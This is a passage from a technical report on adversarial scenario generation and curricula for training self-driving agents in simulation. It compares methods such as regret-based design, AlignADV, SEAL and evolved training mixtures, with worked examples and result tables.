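The Stackelberg model avoided most of this damage. It also reduced crashes under attack. Against the same adversaries, the original agent crashed in 33.2 percent of runs and the retrained agent in 13.4 percent. Collisions per 100 metres fell by a similar proportion, from 0.27 to 0.11, so shorter runs don't explain the drop. The crash rate in ordinary traffic stayed below 18 percent when both sides received equal numbers of updates, and also when the penalty for impossible attacks was removed. Neither the unequal updates nor the penalty alone therefore explains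 the large difference from the simultaneous game.

The retrained agent was nevertheless slightly worse in ordinary traffic than one trained without adversaries. With a single adversary, the gap was wider, at 10.3 percent against 3.4 percent. Penalizing hard attacks much more heavily lowered the crash rate with five adversaries to 11.5 percent, but it also weakened the attacks. The adversaries were also poor models of real drivers, since most runs still ended with two of them colliding. However, the paper reports such collisions even with only one adversary, so this measure may include other ways for an adversary to fail.

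The Stackelberg model retrains the agent throughout and changes the adversaries gradually in response to its policy. It doesn't stop at a failure threshold.

### When fixing one failure causes another

The simultaneous game is an extreme case of forgetting, in which training on new situations damages performance in old ones. The policy uses the same network in every scenario, so a change that improves its driving in one can make it worse in another.

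If a policy has two weights, the gradient of the return might be (3, 1) in a hard scenario and (−1, 2) in an ordinary one. Changing the weights by 0.1 times the first gradient raises the return in the hard scenario by about 1.0 but lowers it in the ordinary one by about 0.1. If the batch contains one of each, the algorithm uses the average gradient, (1, 1.5). Changing the weights by 0.1 times this average raises the return by about 0.45 in the hard scenario and 0.2 in the ordinary one. Mixed batches slow progress on the hard scenario but can prevent the policy from getting worse in ordinary ones.

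Another approach removes only the conflicting part of the update. Gradient episodic memory, a method from 2017, would change the hard scenario's gradient from (3, 1) to (2.8, 1.4). With the same step size, the update then raises the return in the hard scenario by 0.98 and leaves the return in the ordinary one unchanged. The method needs examples of the skills it protects, so engineers have to keep some old scenarios with either approach.

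Storing everything is impractical for agents that train for years. *VLM-C4L* (2025) uses a vision-language model to select useful examples of rare conditions such as fog and sun glare, and replays a core set of earlier data alongside them to add rare cases without losing performance in routine driving. *ContinualDrive* (November 2026) is a benchmark that tests repeated updates of learned driving planners.

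Replaying old scenarios doesn't catch every new problem, because a retrained policy drives differently and gets into different situations. Take the agent that learned to brake at 8 m/s² instead of 6 for a pedestrian. Suppose a car is following it, both are travelling at 10 m/s, and the driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². That driver needed a gap of 10 metres to stop in time before the retraining, and needs 12.1 metres after it. If the gap is 11 metres, the agent avoids the pedestrian but the car behind hits it at about 13 km/h.

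The original scenario can't reveal this if it has no car behind the agent. The generator has to search again for failures in the new behaviour, with other road users present. Before accepting an updated policy, engineers also need to rerun scenarios the agent used to pass, including ones from ordinary traffic.

Liu, the University of Michigan researcher who wrote about the curse of rarity, calls this the "seesaw problem". He told University of Michigan Engineering that retraining fixes one problem, but then another side of it or an entirely new problem appears. He says engineers can either redesign the network, which takes a lot of time and money, or change the training data. Those who change the data tend to add more crashes, but his team found that training worked better when they added near misses as well.

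### What near misses add

A near miss is evidence of a response that worked, but the patent's loop discards it.

In the example with the parked vans, the loop discarded the 14-metre version, which the first policy passed with 0.7 metres to spare, and stored the 10-metre version. Suppose training randomly varies the agent's 0.5-second reaction time by 0.1 seconds. At 14 metres, reacting in 0.6 seconds causes a collision and reacting in 0.5 doesn't, so the algorithm can learn that braking sooner helps. At 10 metres, the car hits the pedestrian whether the agent reacts in 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 seconds. If every collision has the same penalty, the algorithm can't learn from these runs that braking sooner helps.

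The discarded scenario is therefore the better starting point for learning. The loop could store the last version the agent passed together with the first one it failed, without running more simulations. Retesting the agent on the passed version after later rounds would also help show whether it has forgotten what it learned. The passed version won't always be a near miss, though. If the generator takes large steps, the agent may pass one version comfortably and crash badly in the next, so the program should check how close the agent came to crashing in the version it passed.

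The Michigan work grew out of a testing method. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding traffic to challenge a driving agent. They removed moments irrelevant to safety from the training data and joined the critical ones together. This reduced the miles needed for testing by 99.9 percent, according to University of Michigan Engineering, but it didn't improve the driving agent.

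In a 2026 study in *Nature Communications*, the team turned to training the agent, apparently using the dense learning named in the lab's *Software for "Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning"* (2024). The researchers generated near misses and other critical situations in simulation and prioritized them over routine driving. They then tested the agent at Mcity, the university's test facility, and measured a 90 percent improvement in safety performance.

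That is a large gain, and it came from a test with a vehicle, not only from simulation. But the university's announcement doesn't give the crash rates before and after, or separate the effect of near misses from the effect of leaving out routine driving. A 90 percent improvement could mean that crashes fell from ten to one per hundred difficult tests, or from ten to one per million. The result supports the method as a whole more strongly than it supports any particular mixture of crashes and near misses.

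Another reason to include near misses is that they are more common than crashes. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) notes that SHRP2, a large American study of everyday driving, recorded hundreds of crashes but thousands of near-crashes. The paper argues that learning only from crashes wastes most of the available information about where safe driving ends. This argument concerns models that predict crashes, but a critic that estimates the return from each action faces a similar problem.

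A generator can target near misses. *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024) searches for situations between those the agent already handles and those that end in severe collisions, then trains the agent to evade the attack and continue driving. It also measures how critical each near miss was, so that narrow escapes and mild ones count differently.

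The definition of a near miss greatly affects the training mixture. SHRP2 recorded very roughly ten near-crashes for each crash, while Liu's figure for simulated testing is a thousand. At Liu's ratio, sampling evenly from all these events would give about one crash in every thousand training scenarios. Engineers therefore have to set the share of crashes deliberately, as they do with hard and ordinary scenarios.

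## Matching the difficulty to what the agent can learn

A generator that always picks the worst scenario may give the agent nothing to learn from, because reinforcement learning needs both good and bad runs to compare.

Suppose again that a completed route returns 100 and a crash after 60 metres returns −40. If the policy completes the route with probability p, its expected return is 140p − 40. A successful run is 140(1 − p) points above this, and a crash is 140p points below. The average difference between a run and the expected return is therefore

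$$p \cdot 140(1-p) + (1-p) \cdot 140p = 280\,p(1-p)$$

| Chance of success, p | Expected return | Average difference from it | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −26 | 25.2 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 70 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 86 | 25.2 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers call p(1 − p) the learnability of a scenario. It is zero when the agent always crashes or never crashes. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes highly learnable scenarios as those the agent sometimes solves but has not mastered.

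A scenario in which the car crashes whenever it moves can also harm training. A car that never moves scores 0, which is better than −40, so the algorithm makes standing still more likely. The policy may then hesitate in ordinary traffic too. Mei and colleagues blame unsolvable attacks for this kind of overcautious driving.

### Automatic domain randomization and POET

Robotics researchers faced this problem before driving researchers did. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation using automatic domain randomization. The simulator draws each parameter from a range that starts narrow. From time to time, the program sets one parameter to the edge of its range and measures the agent's performance. It widens the range if the agent does well and narrows it if the agent does badly.

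In a driving version, pedestrians might step out 20 to 30 metres ahead of the car. An agent that copes at 20 metres would next train on 18 to 30, and one that fails at that distance would go back to 22 to 30. The method changes its ranges step by step, using performance thresholds, and trains the agent throughout. Unlike the patent's loop, it makes training easier when the agent fails at the edge of a range, and it doesn't store the failed scenario.

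In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and Clune (2019) tested POET, a method that gives each obstacle course its own agent, on simulated two-legged walkers. According to *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021), POET periodically makes altered copies of the courses whose agents perform above a minimum level. It trains each agent on its own course, then tries every agent on every course and replaces a course's agent if another does better there. It also discards new courses that are too easy or too hard for the existing agents.

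POET produced walkers that could handle courses on which direct training failed. It changes its courses step by step and trains continually, but it doesn't search for the point at which a walker first fails. It also produces a collection of specialists, while a car needs a single policy that works on every road.

### Regret

Regret is the gap between the return that the best possible policy would get in a scenario and the return that the current policy gets:

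$$\text{regret}(\pi, s) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', s) - J(\pi, s)$$

In one scenario, a lorry pulls out directly in front of a moving car, and every policy crashes after 10 metres. In another, a car cuts in sharply and the current policy crashes after 60 metres, but a better policy could brake in time and finish the route.

| Scenario | Current policy's return | Best possible return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
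| Lorry pulls out | −90 | −90 | 0 |
| Car cuts in | −40 | 100 | 140 |

A plain adversary picks the lorry scenario because −90 is the lower return, while a generator that maximises regret picks the cut-in, because no policy could do better against the lorry and so regret there is zero. Once the agent has mastered the cut-in, regret falls to zero there too, and the generator must produce another scenario.

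Using regret also changes the worst-case objective from the first section. Instead of looking for the policy with the highest minimum return, training looks for the policy with the lowest maximum regret:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \max_{s \in S} \; \text{regret}(\pi, s)$$

Under the earlier objective, one impossible scenario in S could make all policies look equally bad. Here, every policy has zero regret on that scenario, so it doesn't affect which policy is best.

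A scenario can have high regret but low learnability, or the reverse. If the agent crashes every time in the cut-in scenario, learnability is zero although regret is 140. A better policy would score much higher, but the agent's own runs don't yet include a success to reinforce. The reverse can happen when chance decides the outcome. Suppose a car hidden behind a lorry swerves into the agent's path in half of all runs, too late for any policy to avoid it. Learnability is at its maximum because the success rate is 0.5, but regret is zero because no policy can do better.

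### ACCEL and small edits

ACCEL, introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), keeps a store of scenarios with high estimated regret. Some of the time, it generates a scenario at random, runs the agent in it without training, and stores it if the estimated regret is high enough. The rest of the time, it trains the agent on a stored scenario, makes a small edit to that scenario, and stores the edited version if it passes the same test.

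The small edits matter because a scenario with high regret can still be too hard for the agent to learn from yet. If the agent always fails two cut-ins in the same way, and a perfect driver could survive both, they have the same regret even if one needs much faster braking. The agent is more likely to be able to learn from an edited version of a scenario it has just practised. The patent's loop has a similar effect when it takes small steps and stops at the first failure, because it then stores a scenario only slightly harder than one the agent passed.

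The paper proves that if ACCEL reaches an equilibrium, in which neither the generator nor the agent can gain by changing alone, the agent follows the policy with the lowest maximum regret. It doesn't prove that training will reach an equilibrium. ACCEL changes scenarios step by step and trains one agent continually, but its threshold applies to estimated regret rather than failure.

### Estimating regret without a perfect driver

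Nobody knows the best possible policy for each scenario, so programs have to estimate regret. An earlier method, PAIRED, trains a second agent and uses the difference between the two agents' returns as the estimate. If both crash, the difference is small, which steers the generator away from impossible scenarios. Abouelazm, Weinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios*, object that this takes a lot of computation and that training several agents together may never converge.

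Another estimate of regret replaces the best possible return with the agent's highest return so far in that scenario. This works after the agent has succeeded at least once. If it has always crashed in the cut-in scenario with a return of −40, the estimated regret at the start of the run is −40 − (−40), or zero, and the program can't distinguish the cut-in scenario from the lorry scenario.

Abouelazm and colleagues used the positive value loss, which measures how far runs exceed the critic's predictions:

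$$U = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \max(A_t, 0) \qquad\qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here A_t adds up the critic's errors from step t to the end of the run. The error δ at each step is the reward plus the discounted value of the next situation, minus the value the critic predicted. The factor λ, between 0 and 1, gives later errors less weight. Taking the maximum with zero drops the cases where things went worse than predicted.

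With the earlier returns of 100 and −40, an accurate critic predicts 30 at a success rate of 0.5. Half the runs exceed this by 70, so if we count the error once per run, the estimate averages 35 over all runs. At a success rate of 0.1, the average is 12.6. For any success rate p, the average is 140p(1 − p), so with an accurate critic this estimate ranks scenarios by learnability. Like learnability, it is zero for the cut-in that the agent always fails.

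The critic is often inaccurate, especially when rewards are rare. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that existing regret estimates fail to identify challenging scenarios and that the problem grows with the size of the environment. Their replacement estimate did better in their tests, which did not involve driving.

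### Using these methods for driving

Abouelazm and colleagues applied ACCEL to an agent that drives using a camera. They describe each scenario as a graph whose nodes are positions along the road. A node can hold the agent's car, another road user, an obstacle or nothing. The editor can move the agent's destination, change a vehicle's type or speed, or add and remove road users. Because every node lies on the road, the editor can't put a lorry inside a building, but the scenario may still be impossible for a good driver to get through.

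Training on scenarios matched to what the agent can learn reportedly led to success rates 9 percent higher in light traffic and 21 percent higher in heavy traffic than training on fixed or randomly drawn scenarios, with fewer training steps. The gain may be larger in heavy traffic because scenarios there vary more in difficulty, so random sampling wastes more runs.

Matching difficulty also helps without any generated scenarios. Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, only chose which Waymo recordings to train on. One policy controlled all the trained vehicles in hundreds of scenarios at once. Their program scored recordings by learnability, estimated regret or similar measures, and replayed the high scorers more often. Scores go out of date as the policy changes, so it also favoured recordings that it hadn't used for a while:

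$$P(s) = (1-\rho)\,P_{\text{score}}(s) + \rho\,P_{\text{age}}(s)$$

The first probability is higher for scenarios with high scores, the second is higher for scenarios that have gone unused the longest, and ρ sets the balance between them.

The policy reached a 99 percent success rate a billion steps earlier than with uniform sampling, which cut the training time by 77 percent. Updating the scores took about 1 percent of the training time. These figures measure how fast the agent learned to reach its destination, but they don't show that it would end up safer than an agent with enough time to train on everything. The method doesn't change scenarios or search for failures, so it covers only the training half of the loop.

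### AlignADV: attacks that a good driver can survive

AlignADV, which Mei and colleagues published in June 2026, combines solvable attacks with a way of choosing which scenarios the agent practises. It starts from the same traffic model as CAT and, like CAT, trains agents in MetaDrive on Waymo recordings.

The preference training described earlier compares a path that the rule-based expert survives, τ_w, with one that it doesn't, τ_l. If the expert fails on all 32 predicted paths, the program prefers those on which it gets further along the route. If the expert survives all of them, the program leaves that recording out. For each pair, training lowers the loss

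$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{G(\tau_w)}{G_0(\tau_w)} - \beta \log\frac{G(\tau_l)}{G_0(\tau_l)}\right)$$

where G is the probability that the adjusted generator gives a path, G₀ is the probability before adjustment, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. With the paper's β of 0.05, doubling the probability of the survivable path and halving that of the other lowers the loss to 0.659. The program doesn't need a separate model to score paths, because the comparison between the two is enough.

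### Predicting whether the agent will succeed

AlignADV must also estimate how likely the current policy is to succeed in each stored scenario. Running every scenario for each update would take far more simulator steps than the training itself. The library holds 382 training recordings plus up to five attacks on each, or 2,292 scenarios when full. At about 80 simulator steps per run, trying each one once would take about 183,000 steps, and AlignADV updates its estimates every 25,000 training steps.

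Instead, a network predicts the result. One of its inputs is a "behavioural fingerprint", which records how the policy would steer and accelerate in 149 fixed traffic situations, some typical and others with very short times to collision. The network also receives information about the particular scenario, which doesn't require a new simulation. The program takes 20 moments from an older policy's run in that scenario, works out what the current policy would do at each, and gets ratings of those actions from the policy's own critics and those of two previously trained experts.

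Mei and colleagues trained the predictor on runs by policies saved at different stages of learning. It was right 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 65.4 percent for the best simple rule they tried, which uses the lowest critic rating. In the tenth of cases where it most confidently predicted failure, the agent failed 88.5 percent of the time. Without the fingerprint, the predictor's overall accuracy was 72.8 percent and the failure rate in its most confident tenth was 87.4 percent, so most of the useful information came from the actions and ratings within the scenario.

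The probability of choosing a scenario for training is proportional to one minus the predicted success rate. This differs from weighting by learnability. Suppose the library has three scenarios:

| Predicted success | Share of training, AlignADV | Share of training, learnability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 21% |

AlignADV trains the agent most on the scenarios it is most likely to fail. An impossible scenario would get the highest weight, so this rule makes sense only if the preference training has already removed such scenarios. Even a solvable scenario may get too much weight early on, when the agent has no successful runs in it to learn from.

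The program limits this danger by introducing attacks gradually. The chance of generating one at the beginning of a run rises steadily from zero at the start of training to 90 percent at the halfway point, then stays there. If a recording already has five attacks, a new one replaces the oldest, which was aimed at an earlier version of the policy.

AlignADV continually retrains the agent and targets its attacks at the agent's recent driving behavior. It doesn't make an attack harder step by step or search until performance falls below a failure threshold.

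### What AlignADV achieved

Mei and colleagues tested the trained agents on 98 other recordings, both unaltered and with attacks. The table shows the crash rates and how much they varied between repeated training runs.

| Training scenarios and how the program chose them | Normal traffic | Adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay, at random | 18.65% ± 2.70 | 40.31% ± 1.49 |
| CAT attacks, at random | 15.95% ± 1.30 | 35.77% ± 1.95 |
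| Solvable attacks, at random | 14.79% ± 2.57 | 33.27% ± 1.34 |
| Solvable attacks, by a fixed difficulty score | 14.70% ± 2.32 | 35.50% ± 4.37 |
| Solvable attacks, by the agent's past results | 14.85% ± 1.07 | 34.97% ± 1.85 |
| Full method: solvable attacks, by predicted success | 11.80% ± 1.78 | 31.37% ± 3.51 |

The evidence that solvable attacks help by themselves is weak. In normal traffic, the difference from CAT is only 1.16 percentage points, and the spreads overlap. About 96 percent of the generator's paths were already solvable before the preference training, so there were few unsolvable paths to remove. Those few may still have had a disproportionate effect, because CAT picks the path most likely to cause a crash, and an unsolvable path is probably more likely to be picked than a solvable one.

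The evidence for the predictor is stronger. With the same kind of attacks, choosing at random, by a fixed difficulty score or by the agent's past results gave crash rates close to 15 percent in normal traffic, while choosing by predicted success gave 11.80 percent. The difference is about three crashes across 98 test recordings. In adversarial traffic, the full method's advantage over random choice is smaller than the variation between its own training runs.

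The agent trained with the full method completed 79.30 percent of its route in normal traffic, compared with 75.73 percent for CAT's agent, so its lower crash rate didn't come from stopping more. But it still crashed in nearly a third of the adversarial tests, even though it had trained against these attacks.

AlignADV also learned faster. It brought the crash rate in normal traffic below 16 percent in 564,274 training steps, 40.6 percent fewer than the 950,002 CAT took. CAT's final crash rate was 15.95 percent, so it only just reached the target by the end of training, and a slightly different target could have given a very different percentage. The step counts leave out the simulations needed beforehand to label the path pairs and train the predictor.

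### Raising intensity and frequency together

A simpler option is to make training harder on a fixed timetable. Nie and colleagues did this in September 2025 with the generator that can blend realistic and aggressive driving. Their dual curriculum raises both the aggressiveness of attacks and how often they occur. Aggressiveness follows

$$\lambda(t) = \lambda_{\text{start}} + (\lambda_{\text{end}} - \lambda_{\text{start}})\,\frac{t}{T}$$

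where t is the current training step and T is the total number of steps. The probability of an attack rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over the first half of training. The weight on danger when the program picks a path also rises, from 0.5 to 1.

They trained agents on 300 recordings and tested them on 70 others, using the generator's most aggressive setting.

| Training | Crash rate | Route completion |
|---|---|---|
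| Dual curriculum | 31% | 69% |
| CAT | 37% | 58% |
| Log replay | 44% | 62% |
| Rule-based attacks | 33% | 50% |

The agent trained on rule-based attacks crashed almost as rarely as the one trained with the dual curriculum, but it completed only half the route. Dividing crash rate by route completion, as before, gives about 45 crashes per 100 full routes for the dual curriculum, 64 for CAT and 66 for rule-based attacks. The test used the same generator as the dual curriculum, which favours the agent trained with that curriculum. The comparison also doesn't include an agent trained with this generator at a constant level of aggression, so we can't tell how much the timetable contributed.

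The timetable doesn't depend on the agent's progress, so an agent that learns slowly will face frequent attacks by the halfway point even if it can't yet handle ordinary traffic. A mastery threshold would prevent this by delaying them until the agent was ready. Nie and colleagues suggest adapting the generator to the agent's progress in future work. Their generator picks one of several predicted paths for each attack, so they retrain the agent without gradually changing a scenario or stopping at a failure threshold.

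### Grading an adversary by its stage of training

To adjust difficulty, a program needs a scale for it. *Quantitative Representation of Scenario Difficulty for Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds one by saving an adversary at different stages of its training. The adversary is a car in CARLA, trained by reinforcement learning to cut in on the agent, slow it down and hit it. Its average return rises as it improves. The scale uses the five saved versions whose returns were closest to 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of the maximum.

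Each version then drove in random traffic while the program recorded its actions. A network learned to imitate all five, with the difficulty level as an extra input, so it can also produce levels in between, such as 0.5. At level 0.2, the adversary changed speed smoothly and had little effect on the car behind, while at 0.5 it interfered more noticeably.

This lets a training program raise the difficulty in small steps. But equal increases in the adversary's return may not make scenarios harder for the agent by equal amounts. The adversary gets a bonus of 200 for a collision, so its return can jump once it learns to cause them, and the agent's crash rate may jump too. An early version of the adversary may also be weak because it drives badly, not because it simulates a milder danger. And since the adversary trained against one particular agent, another agent might find level 0.6 harder than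 level 0.8. Yang and colleagues used the scale to generate graded scenarios but didn't retrain the agent on them.

### Lamarck's Driving School: evolving the whole mixture

All these methods assume that some measurable property, such as regret, predicted failure or aggressiveness, makes a scenario useful for training. In *Lamarck's Driving School*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested usefulness directly by training policies on different mixtures of scenarios and keeping the mixtures that produced the best drivers.

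Each of ten candidates has a policy and a description of the traffic it will train in, including density, speed and typical time to collision. For each candidate, the program picks matching scenarios from a pool of 400 Waymo recordings and 2,168 variants of them, and trains the policy for 25,000 steps. It then scores the policy on 100 separate recordings, mainly by how often it succeeds, with deductions for collisions and leaving the road. The program creates the next ten candidates by copying, combining or altering the best traffic descriptions, and the new candidates inherit the trained policies. This kind of inheritance is called Lamarckian, after the naturalist Lamarck, who believed that animals pass on abilities they acquire during their lives.

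After 12 generations, Ye and colleagues averaged the best descriptions from neighbouring generations to get a fixed training plan with six stages:

| Training steps | Traffic |
|---|---|
| 0–25,000 | Dense, with short gaps between cars |
| 25,000–75,000 | Smooth and well spaced |
| 75,000–150,000 | Fast, dense and abrupt |
| 150,000–250,000 | Sparse, on roads with more complicated edges |
| 250,000–275,000 | Slow, with long times to collision |
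| 275,000–300,000 | Calm and well spaced |

The plan puts the most demanding traffic in the middle of training and ends with calm driving, whereas the dual curriculum ends with its most aggressive attacks.

The researchers then trained five new agents from scratch for each method, all for 300,000 steps, and tested them on 100 Waymo recordings and 83 from nuScenes.

| Training | Overall score | Crash rate, Waymo | Crash rate, nuScenes |
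|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 78.6 | 18.2% | 22.2% |
| Three stages, easy to hard | 79.8 | 15.2% | 22.9% |
| CAT | 80.1 | 16.2% | 20.0% |
| Six-stage plan | 82.7 | 13.2% | 21.9% |
| Best policy from the evolution itself | 84.0 | 16.0% | 13.3% |

The six-stage plan had the highest overall score of the four methods that trained new agents. On nuScenes, however, its agents crashed about as often as those trained on log replay. Their advantage came from leaving the road less often, in 5.3 percent of runs compared with 9.4 percent. The last row shows a single policy from a search that used 3 million training steps, ten times as many as one run of the plan, so comparing it with the others isn't fair.

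Ye and colleagues also replaced the evolved mixtures with random ones, and the best policy's score fell from 84.0 to 71.8. Plain log replay scored 78.6, so changing the mixture at random may be worse than not changing it. But this was one run, and differences between repeated runs could explain part of the drop.

The method alters its traffic descriptions step by step and trains policies throughout, but it selects them by driving performance after training and has no failure threshold. The six stages come from a single search, and neither of the paper's two ablations tests their order. Training agents on the same six mixtures in reverse order, or all mixed together, would show whether the order matters or the agents just benefited from a better selection of scenarios.

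## Whether the trained agents are safer in new situations

A lower crash rate on generated scenarios shows that the agent copes better with that generator's attacks, but not that it is a safer driver overall. Suppose a generator always attacks from the left lane. An agent that learns to keep to the right edge of its lane will crash less often in the test, but this habit won't help when a car pulls out of a driveway on the right.

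### Testing an agent on its own generator

A test is circular when the same generator makes both the training and the test scenarios. Researchers usually build the test scenarios from recordings the agent hasn't seen, so it can't pass by memorising particular streets, but the generator still makes them harder by the same rule it used in training.

Nie and colleagues measured the effect by testing each of their agents on attacks from three generators. The table gives crash rates.

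| Trained on | Nie's attacks | CAT attacks | Rule-based attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual curriculum (Nie's generator) | 31% | 30.7% | 33.4% |
| CAT | 37% | 29.8% | 38.9% |
| Rule-based attacks | 33% | 34.8% | 29.3% |
| Log replay | 44% | 45.4% | 46.1% |

In each column, the agent trained with that column's generator has the lowest crash rate. On attacks from CAT's generator, CAT's agent crashed 15.6 percentage points less often than the agent trained on log replay. On the other two kinds of attack, the difference was about 7 points, so more than half of the gain did not carry over. The dual-curriculum agent kept almost all of its gain when tested on attacks from the other generators.

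The bias isn't always this large. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) introduces ADV-0, whose attacker tries to lower the agent's total return instead of only causing collisions, so it can also exploit an agent that stalls or leaves the road. ADV-0 alternates between updating the attacker and the agent. Its theory defines failure as a return below a threshold, but the implementation uses a graded score instead and doesn't stop at the first failure.

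The researchers trained agents with six reinforcement-learning algorithms and averaged the results. Agents trained with ADV-0 crashed in 28.9 percent of runs against ADV-0's attacks, compared with 37.4 percent for agents trained on log replay. The improvement was similar against three other generators, at 7.6 to 9.7 points, but smaller in normal traffic, at 5 points. Agents trained with CAT did no better against CAT's attacks than agents trained on rule-based attacks, with crash rates of 31.3 and 31.1 percent.

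The same paper derives a lower limit on how well the agent will do in real traffic:

$$J(\pi, \text{real}) \ge J(\pi, \text{attacks}) - \frac{\gamma\sqrt{2}\,V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D}$$

Here V_max is the highest value any situation can have, and D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the attacking generator and the traffic model it started from. With a typical discount γ of 0.99, the factor in front of the square root is 140 times V_max. Even if D is only 0.01, the formula subtracts 14 times V_max, so it guarantees nothing. The subtracted amount is smaller than V_max only if D is below about 0.00005. The proof also assumes that real traffic stays close to the traffic model, which is least certain for rare events. The proof is a reason to keep attacks near normal driving, but it isn't enough to certify that a car is safe.

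### Better tests

The easiest way to test agents in new situations is to use attacks from another generator, but the generators in these comparisons are closely related. They all change the path of one nearby car in a Waymo recording and run in MetaDrive. An agent could do well against all of them with no experience of other conditions, such as fog.

Agents can be tested without the scenario generator by using real near-accidents kept out of training. For this test, ADV-0 searched the Waymo data for dangerous or unusual recordings, such as those with a time to collision below 0.4 seconds. In traffic that could react, ADV-0's agents had near misses in 63 percent of runs, compared with 83 percent for CAT's agents and 90 percent for agents trained on log replay. A near miss here means coming close without colliding, so these figures have to be read alongside crash rates.

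Testing an agent in a second simulator can reveal that it has adapted to the physics of the first. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) found in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* that their policies made no meaningful progress in the CARLA simulator because they steered too much or too little. The policies could handle CARLA only after the researchers randomly varied how strongly the training cars responded to steering and acceleration.

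A test track adds real tyres, sensors and delays, as in the Mcity test of dense learning. Track testing is the closest of these tests to actual driving, but it allows far fewer runs.

### SEAL: testing on difficult real traffic

*SEAL* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2024) combined a new generator with a test on real scenarios. It uses the same network as CAT to propose 32 paths for one nearby car, the adversary, but differs in how it chooses a path and how the adversary then drives.

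CAT looks for a path that would have hit the agent's car in its recent drives. SEAL trains a network to predict two scores for the coming run:

$$f_{\text{coll}} = e^{-d_{\min}/b} \qquad\qquad f_{\text{diff}} = 1 - e^{-\frac{1}{b}\sum_t e_t}$$

Here, d_min is the smallest distance between the two cars in metres, e_t is the distance between the agent's position at step t and its position at the same step of the previous run, and b is 8. The first score is high when the cars come close, and the second is high when the adversary makes the agent brake or swerve. SEAL adds the two scores, averages the sum over the agent's last five drives, and picks the path with the highest average.

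Suppose one path passes 2 metres from the agent's car without changing how the agent drives. Its total score is 0.78. Another path stays 4 metres away but makes the agent brake, so that the differences in position add up to 16 metres. This path scores 0.61 for closeness and 0.86 for changing the agent's driving. Its total is 1.47, so SEAL picks it even though it is further from a collision.

CAT's adversary then follows its path whatever the agent does. SEAL's adversary follows its path until shortly before the moment of greatest danger, then switches to a policy that performs a series of "skills", which are one-second sequences of driving. The researchers cut these from simulated drives and separated those that led to a collision or near miss from the harmless ones. A network learned which dangerous skills suit which situation, so the adversary can respond to the agent. In one example, it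 slowed down until the agent caught up, then moved away at the last moment. Stoler and colleagues call the skills human-like, but the demonstrations came from MetaDrive's rule-based driver.

SEAL chooses attacks based on the agent's recent runs and retrains the agent throughout. It doesn't make one scenario harder step by step or stop at a failure threshold. GOOSE, the other generator in the comparison, is closer to a step-by-step search. It uses reinforcement learning to reshape the adversary's recorded path, and observes the result of each change before making the next. The researchers limited it to five changes.

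The researchers trained each agent for a million steps on 400 recordings and repeated the training four times. They then tested the agents on 100 other recordings, both unaltered and with each kind of attack. For a fifth test, they used 100 real recordings from the 20% of the Waymo data that scored highest for safety relevance. Each cell gives the median crash rate, then the median success rate.

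| Test scenarios | Trained without attacks | GOOSE | CAT | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOSE attacks | 37%, 41% | 35%, 37% | 27%, 35% | 27%, 44% |
| CAT attacks | 46%, 32% | 47%, 25% | 32%, 32% | 32%, 42% |
| SEAL attacks | 50%, 33% | 46%, 26% | 34%, 31% | 36%, 38% |
| Unaltered recordings | 21%, 48% | 23%, 44% | 15%, 50% | 15%, 59% |
| Hard real recordings | 38%, 28% | 42%, 19% | 38%, 24% | 29%, 38% |

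CAT's agent crashed less on all three kinds of attack than the agent trained without attacks, but it had no advantage on the hard real recordings. Testing with another generator would not have revealed this.

Under CAT's own attacks, the agent trained with CAT completed no more drives than the agent trained without attacks. It crashed less often but left the road in 40 percent of runs, compared with 22 percent for the other agent.

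SEAL's gains mostly carried over from its own attacks to the hard real recordings. Compared with agents trained without attacks, SEAL's agents crashed 28 percent less often on its attacks and 24 percent less often on the recordings. Their success rate was 5 percentage points higher on the attacks and 10 points higher on the recordings. This is some of the best evidence that training on generated attacks can help in situations that were not generated.

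The evidence is still thin. A difference of 9 points on 100 recordings is nine crashes, and some crashes probably happened only because the other cars replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react to the agent. The paper's headline improvement of more than 20 percent is relative. SEAL's success rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than that of the best rival in each test. On the hard recordings, SEAL's agent succeeded in 38 percent of cases, compared with 97 percent for replaying the original drivers' paths.

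### Attacks that carry over to a real vehicle

Two of the patent's inventors, Abeysirigoonawardena and Shkurti, later helped test whether failures found in a simulation also happen outside it. *Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering* (Abeysirigoonawardena, Xie and colleagues, 2023) builds its simulation with a neural radiance field, a network that learns from photographs to draw a scene from new viewpoints. The network is differentiable, so a gradient can pass from the car's path back to the colour of an object beside the road.

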